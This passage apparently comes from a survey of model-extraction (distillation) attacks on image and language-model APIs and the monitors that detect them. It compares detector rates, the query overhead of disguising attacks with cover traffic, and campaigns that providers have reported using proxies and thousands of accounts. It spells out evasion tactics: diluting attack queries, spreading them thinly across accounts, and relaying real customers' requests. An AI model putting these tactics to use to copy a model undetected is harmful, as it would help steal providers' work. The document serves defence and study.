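Most detector papers report overhead for an attacker who gets natural samples without effort. Yao and colleagues let the attacker fill each batch of 50 with benign images until FDINet accepted it. For 50,000 attack queries against a CIFAR-10 victim, this took between 77,732 and 163,709 benign images, depending on the attack. CIFAR-10 contains only 60,000 images, so the attacker would have to repeat images, which a check for duplicates could reveal, or have more data of the victim's kind than its developers had. In the second case, the benign images would be the best training data in the query stream. The queries spent on them would therefore not be pure waste, but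 the effort of collecting them would add to the attacker's loss.

The same paper's overhead percentages give total queries relative to useful ones, in spite of the plus sign. For one attack it reports 128,924 additional queries and an overhead of "+357.85%". The 50,000 attack queries and 128,924 cover queries total 178,924, which is 3.58 times the original number. FDINet's overhead therefore runs from 2.5 to 5.8, not from 3.5 to 6.8, the range given above from a literal reading. An attacker with 100,000 queries and an overhead of 2.5 would have 40,000 useful ones. On Pal and colleagues' clothing task, that reduction would lower the random-photograph attacker's accuracy by at most about 10 points.

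Detection rates also need to be compared at the same false-positive rate to show how much a detector hinders attackers. The Mahalanobis detector caught more of the most diluted text windows than the MMD did, but at a far higher false-positive rate. Suppose that attack queries make up 5% of each of 100 windows among a provider's 100,000. At the rates given above, the Mahalanobis detector would raise about 70 correct alarms and 14,200 false ones, and the MMD 59 correct and 300 false. No provider could block accounts automatically on the Mahalanobis detector's alarms, so its higher detection rate would hinder attackers little.

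To compare detectors fairly, Khilar sets each detector's threshold so that it raises false alarms in 1% of the benign test windows. The two-scale detector then caught 80% of undisguised mathematics attacks, and the MMD detector caught 58%. When natural prompts made up half of each account's queries, the rates fell to 24% and 7%. A provider can't set thresholds this way in practice, because it doesn't know in advance which windows are benign, but the method separates how well a detector ranks windows from how strict its threshold is.

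The threshold also determines the overhead. By the mixture rule, a stream passes VarDetect if its attack share is below roughly $\delta/\Delta$, where $\delta$ is the threshold and $\Delta$ the MMD of the undiluted attack, so the attacker needs an overhead of about $\Delta/\delta$. On clothing, where $\Delta$ lies between 1.5 and 2.5, this gives 6 to 10 at a threshold of 0.25 and 3 to 5 at 0.5. The stricter threshold doubles the attacker's overhead, but it also raises alarms on customers who send clothes from classes absent from the victim model's training data. Part of the reported overhead therefore depends on the provider's choice to accept these false alarms.

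Overhead figures usually assume that the attacker knows the monitor's threshold and that the provider never changes it. Yao and colleagues call their result a lower bound for this reason. An attacker who has to guess the threshold would either send more cover queries than necessary or risk losing the account. A real attack probably has a higher overhead than these figures, although nobody has measured how much higher.

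A large query overhead may cost little money. At the 2019 price that Chen and colleagues used, 100,000 image queries cost about $155. Hiding them among cover queries at an attack share of 10% would raise the bill to about $1,550, which is little compared with the cost of collecting and labelling a large dataset. Language-model providers usually charge by the length of the text, so short cover queries cost less than long useful ones, and sending 10 times as many queries may multiply the bill by much less than 10.

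Some attackers lose accuracy and also need extra queries. The adaptive attacker in Liu and colleagues' study lost about nine points of accuracy by choosing text that resembled ordinary queries, and detection still didn't drop until 95% of the traffic in the window was benign. If all that traffic had to come from its own account, the attacker would have to pay for 20 queries per useful answer.

### Whether evasion is expensive

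There is good evidence that evasion substantially reduces what some attackers gain. In Khilar's test, every attack that passed all the detectors lost at least 58% of the gain it would have made undisguised. Pal and colleagues' learning curves imply that an attacker who queries a road-sign classifier with random photographs loses about a third of its accuracy at an overhead of 10. In both cases, the attacker had too few inputs that were both useful and ordinary.

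The opposing view is that a patient attacker with good data can evade detection with few extra queries and little loss of accuracy. If the attacker's inputs are as close to the victim's domain as Atli and colleagues expect, it doesn't need to disguise its queries, and every query is useful. HODA's tolerance of photographs of the right objects from another collection supports this view. Most detector papers assume the attacker lacks such data, so their measurements can't show that evasion would take many more queries or greatly reduce accuracy for an attacker who has it.

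Waiting keeps the number of queries per week low and spreads the bill over time, but it doesn't create useful prompts that look ordinary. In Khilar's test, the least visible stream ran out of new mathematics prompts, and sending more than three times as many queries brought no further gain. An attacker without a source of such prompts still ends up with a poor surrogate, even if it is patient. A large stock of them reduces the need for patience, because the attacker can behave like an active customer from the start.

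How easily an attacker can collect a large stock of data like the victim's depends on the skill they want to copy. Unlabelled photographs of common objects are easy to find, and the victim supplies the labels. For a skill that customers rarely ask about, such as the mathematics that made up 1.48% of Khilar's logs, the attacker has to find or write prompts that few real users would send. The results showing large increases in queries or losses of accuracy come from this second kind of case. None of the detector tests described here trained a surrogate for an attacker who had a large stock of the victim's own kind of data. A provider can estimate which case applies by measuring how much of its ordinary traffic uses each skill it wants to protect.

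## Language-model services and the campaigns their providers have reported

Most of the figures given so far for the overhead of evasion come from attacks on image classifiers through a single account. Language-model providers receive text, on which monitors designed for images mostly fail, and the campaigns they have reported used thousands of accounts.

### Image monitors on text

Liu and colleagues ran several older detectors on text queries, keeping each one's original scoring rule where they could. PRADA flagged benign and attack streams about equally often, so its alarms did not help identify attackers. SEAT, which counts pairs of similar queries, did no better, flagging 14.3% of benign accounts and 15.0% of attacking ones. In its designers' tests on images, SEAT's false positive rate had stayed below 0.05%.

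PRADA detects the spike in distances between queries that a fixed step in pixel values produces. Prompts have no pixels, so the monitor has to pass them through a sentence encoder, and the distance between two prompts then depends on how the encoder represents meaning. Text attackers don't usually make one query from another by a step of fixed length in that space, so their streams have no spike at one distance. The distances between ordinary prompts apparently don't form the bell-shaped curve that PRADA's test associates with benign users either, since half of the benign streams failed the test.

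Attack prompts, such as Wikipedia sentences or reading-comprehension questions, are also ordinary text when read one at a time. DATE, a network trained to recognise unusual text, scored an AUC of 49.5% on individual extraction queries, which is no better than guessing. Its designers had reported 69.7% to 95.9% on news articles and newsgroup posts. Scoring each query by its distance from the centre of benign traffic did somewhat better, at 70.1%, but the same method had reached at least 97.6% at recognising off-topic requests.

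SEAT also assumes that extraction queries resemble each other. This is true of perturbed images, which are near copies of their parents. Liu and colleagues kept this assumption when they adapted SEAT to text, and their version caught 64.3% of windows of pure attack traffic. That is nine of their fourteen pairs of attack and benign sources, so in the other five the attack queries were probably less alike than the ordinary ones. Sentences taken from all over Wikipedia, for example, can easily be more varied than the questions customers send to a service with a single task. A two-sided rule, which also raises an alarm when there are too few similar pairs of queries, caught all the pure attack windows but increased false positives from 7.0% to 13.0%.

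### Ordinary prompts against templates

The text-window MMD test caught every window of pure attack traffic in its designers' study. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark, reports an attack that the test missed completely. Two of the test's designers also co-wrote the benchmark.

The benchmark tested three monitors against two attacks of 1,000 queries each. SeqKD trains the surrogate on the victim's answers to prompts from a fixed pool. Four fifths of the pool are prompts that real users sent to chatbots, and the rest are questions from eleven public datasets. QEDKS writes its own queries. It began with three seed questions and expanded them into 498 queries from templates and 499 follow-up questions about the victim's answers. The monitors checked the queries in batches of 50.

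| Monitor | SeqKD batches caught | QEDKS batches caught | False alarms on benign batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-window MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |

The false-positive rates come from four benign batches, so PRADA's 25% is a single false alarm. A monitor with no false alarms in four batches could still have a true false-positive rate of up to about 53%. The detection rates come from 20 batches each, which is enough to show a large difference between the attacks. Templates and follow-up questions repeat the same subjects in the same form, which both the MMD and SEAT can measure. SeqKD's prompts are mostly questions that users really ask.

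Small batches probably account for part of the MMD's failure. If the benign traffic contained none of the public dataset questions, those questions would act as an attack share of 20%, giving $n\rho^2 = 50 \times 0.2^2 = 2$ in a batch of 50. The window-size test above suggests that the MMD misses many windows at this value. A single window holding all 1,000 queries would raise the product to 40, and the monitor would probably catch the attack. If the benign traffic contained similar questions, a longer window would help much less. The default window of 1,500 is longer than the whole attack, so a provider that monitors accounts separately would need a shorter one.

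It is unclear what the attacker gives up by sending ordinary prompts. With one pair of models, the SeqKD surrogate averaged 61.10% accuracy on six tests and the QEDKS surrogate 59.10%. With the pair that the benchmark used to test defences, SeqKD reached 57.62% and QEDKS 63.34%. The two attacks used different training settings, with learning rates that differed tenfold, so the queries alone can't explain either gap. With the first pair, SeqKD did as well with 100 queries (60.70%), which fill only two batches, as with 10,000 (60.54%). The surrogate had probably learned little beyond the style of the answers, like the more capable surrogates in Khilar's tests.

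### What providers say has happened

Providers usually call extraction "distillation", the general term for training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of copying the capabilities of Claude, Anthropic's language model. It reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax.

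These are one side's claims, and Fortune (2026) reported them as allegations. Anthropic's post includes no response from the three companies and summarises the evidence for its attributions without publishing it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, and the post uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. But several other organisations have given similar accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect model outputs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of Google's Gemini models. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time, and it attributes such attacks to unnamed private companies and researchers around the world. According to Khilar, a joint US government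 advisory of 2026 also describes industrial-scale campaigns that switch automatically to other routes of access when one closes.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) said that seven labs based in China had run further campaigns since February. It attributed the largest, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July, to Alibaba. It also alleged that Moonshot passed its own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi models, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

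| Campaign, as the provider describes it | Volume | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | over 16 million exchanges | about 24,000 | about 670 in total |
| Alibaba | over 151 million exchanges, nearly 3 million a day at the peak | more than 3,500 at the peak | up to about 850 a day at the peak |
| Moonshot's relayed requests | almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | about 6 a day |
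| Unnamed actor, against Gemini | over 100,000 prompts | not given | unknown |

The averages hide large differences. Anthropic says Moonshot's part of the February total ran through hundreds of accounts, which works out to more than 3,000 exchanges per account. Even so, none of these campaigns resembles the attack in most detector papers, where the attacker sends every query from one account and makes that account's statistics look normal.

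### Campaigns that barely imitated ordinary use

Alibaba's alleged campaign added the same fixed prompt to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering. At the peak rate, an account would have filled a window of 1,500 queries in less than two days. The text-window test never missed the template attack described above, even at a 5% attack share. The February campaigns, as Anthropic describes them, also imitated ordinary queries poorly. Hundreds of accounts sent variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, all targeting the same narrow capability. In another case, a lab sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for obtaining Claude's reasoning, before launching a larger campaign.

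The published monitors could probably detect such campaigns, but the comparison isn't exact. The template in the test surrounded short questions and made up much of the text. A fixed instruction attached to a long programming task makes up less of the request, so it might affect a sentence encoder's output less. A provider could instead search for the repeated wording directly.

A campaign can also escape detection without imitating users if its queries cover many subjects. In Khilar's development weeks, the two-scale detector caught 93% of attacks that used generated mathematics questions and 62% of those that used generated programming questions, but only 1% of those that used Alpaca, a dataset of generated instructions on many subjects. An attacker who wants to copy a model's general behaviour may therefore be harder to catch than one who wants to copy a single skill, even when no user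 wrote the questions.

The reports can't show how common good imitation is, since a provider can report only the campaigns it has found. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns through network addresses, request metadata and similar evidence. An attacker who left fewer such traces and sent ordinary-looking queries would be missing from the published record.

### Cover traffic from real customers

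Some of the alleged campaigns used real customers' requests as cover queries, which are better cover than a dataset can provide. Anthropic says that the labs reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access to AI models. It says one proxy ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests from its other customers. Anthropic doesn't say what share of the traffic was distillation, so the overhead is unknown. Overhead would be a poor measure of the attacker's cost anyway, because the proxy's customers wanted answers to the cover queries and presumably paid for them, whereas the attackers in the detector tests had to pay for every cover query themselves.

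When a company relays its customers' requests, the same query serves the customer and trains the surrogate. Khilar's hidden attackers were short of prompts that were both useful and natural, and one had only 2,933 real mathematics prompts. Mathematics prompts made up 1.48% of Khilar's chat logs. If the requests that Moonshot allegedly relayed had the same share, they would have included about 4,400 mathematics prompts in ten days. A company with many users keeps receiving natural prompts, so it may not suffer the large accuracy losses that Khilar measured.

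Relayed traffic may also follow the same distribution as some honest customers' queries. If the match is exact, the law-matching bound described above applies, and no monitor that reads only queries can tell the relaying account from those customers. Khilar calls relays the most important open experiment but did not simulate them, so nobody has tested whether the match is that close. An account that carries many people's requests may jump between unrelated subjects and languages in a way that one person's account doesn't. A relay that forwards only the most valuable requests also changes the mix. The customers of one company's chatbot may ask for different things than the customers of another's.

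According to Anthropic, Moonshot also sent requests to recover Claude's full reasoning from the saved exchanges. Customers didn't write these requests, so a monitor might be able to detect them even if it missed the relayed customer requests.

Anthropic also says that some labs bought recorded exchanges from proxy operators. Such a buyer sends the victim no queries. The victim sees only the people who asked the original questions, and a monitor that correctly classifies them as ordinary users cannot detect the sale.

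### Why thinly spread accounts pass

The accounts in the alleged relay averaged about 39 requests a week, close to the 33 a week of Khilar's simulated accounts, which the per-account monitors almost never caught. Such an account has an ordinary volume by design. All 33 of its questions may be about school mathematics, but some students also ask about little else.

Detection gets harder as the number of accounts grows. A provider that watches 300 accounts and tolerates a false alarm in 1% of weeks can allow each account a weekly false-alarm probability of only about one in 30,000. With 100,000 accounts, that falls to one in ten million. To be flagged, an attacking account must then look stranger than almost any honest account does in any week, including accounts whose users paste the same request all day, and 33 queries rarely provide that much evidence.

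Khilar tried combining the accounts' separate scores with Higher Criticism, a test for whether slightly more accounts than usual look odd. It too caught at most 1% of the attacks, and it raised false alarms in 7.5% of weeks. The scores show how unusual each account is but not whether the accounts are unusual in the same way, so fifty people with fifty different hobbies can produce the same scores as fifty accounts collecting the same kind of answer.

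Query content becomes more useful once a provider has found part of the group by other means. When Khilar supplied 30% of the attacking accounts as known members, a search for accounts that deviated in the same direction recovered 96% to 100% of the group. This overstates what a provider could achieve, because it assumes that the provider knows the group's size and sets the threshold on the test windows. The result still fits Anthropic's description of its investigations, which relied on metadata as well as prompt patterns.

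Khilar also suggests a test that exploits the account switching described in the US advisory. The provider slows down a suspicious group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether the group's work moves to other accounts. Because the weeks are random, the probability of a false result doesn't depend on how ordinary traffic changes, and an attacker can't corrupt the test by growing slowly. In simulations, the test caught every campaign that reassigned its work, but it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time. With twelve one-week blocks, the test takes about three months, and it slows the service for any innocent account in the group.

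### Honest customers who send the same questions

Companies that use language models test them before buying, after each new release and whenever they change their own software. Many of these tests use public question sets, which are also a convenient source of extraction queries. The SeqKD attacker in the October benchmark drew part of its pool from the training questions of GSM8K. Anyone who evaluates a model on GSM8K sends its 1,319 test questions, which would fill nearly nine tenths of a 1,500-query window with the same kind of problem.

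The honest groups in Khilar's simulation ran these test questions. The table compares how often three detectors raised alarms for those groups and for a 50-account extraction attack in the weeks not used in the design.

| Detector | Extraction with mathematics questions | Honest test run, 10 accounts | Honest test run, 3 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-scale | 86% | 87% | 88% |
| Comparison of directions | 100% | 100% | 34% |
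| Highest score among up to 20 suspicious groups | 97% | 97% | 93% |

Only the comparison of directions gave noticeably better results for honest testers, and only when the work was split across three accounts. Khilar measured the detectors' false-positive rates of about 2% on chat logs without simulated test runs, so those rates don't include these groups. A provider whose customers often evaluate models would have a higher false-positive rate.

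A shared topic sets off these alarms, whatever the reason for it. Khilar designed the two-scale detector to recognise machine-generated questions, but in the development weeks it caught coordinated use of human-written GSM8K questions more often (94%) than that of generated ones (79%).

Honest grading work can also look like extraction. Anthropic says the tasks DeepSeek gave Claude included grading answers against a list of criteria, which could supply the reward signal for training another model. Businesses ask language models to grade answers in the same way when they check their own products. The two uses differ in what the customer does with the grades afterwards, which the queries don't show.
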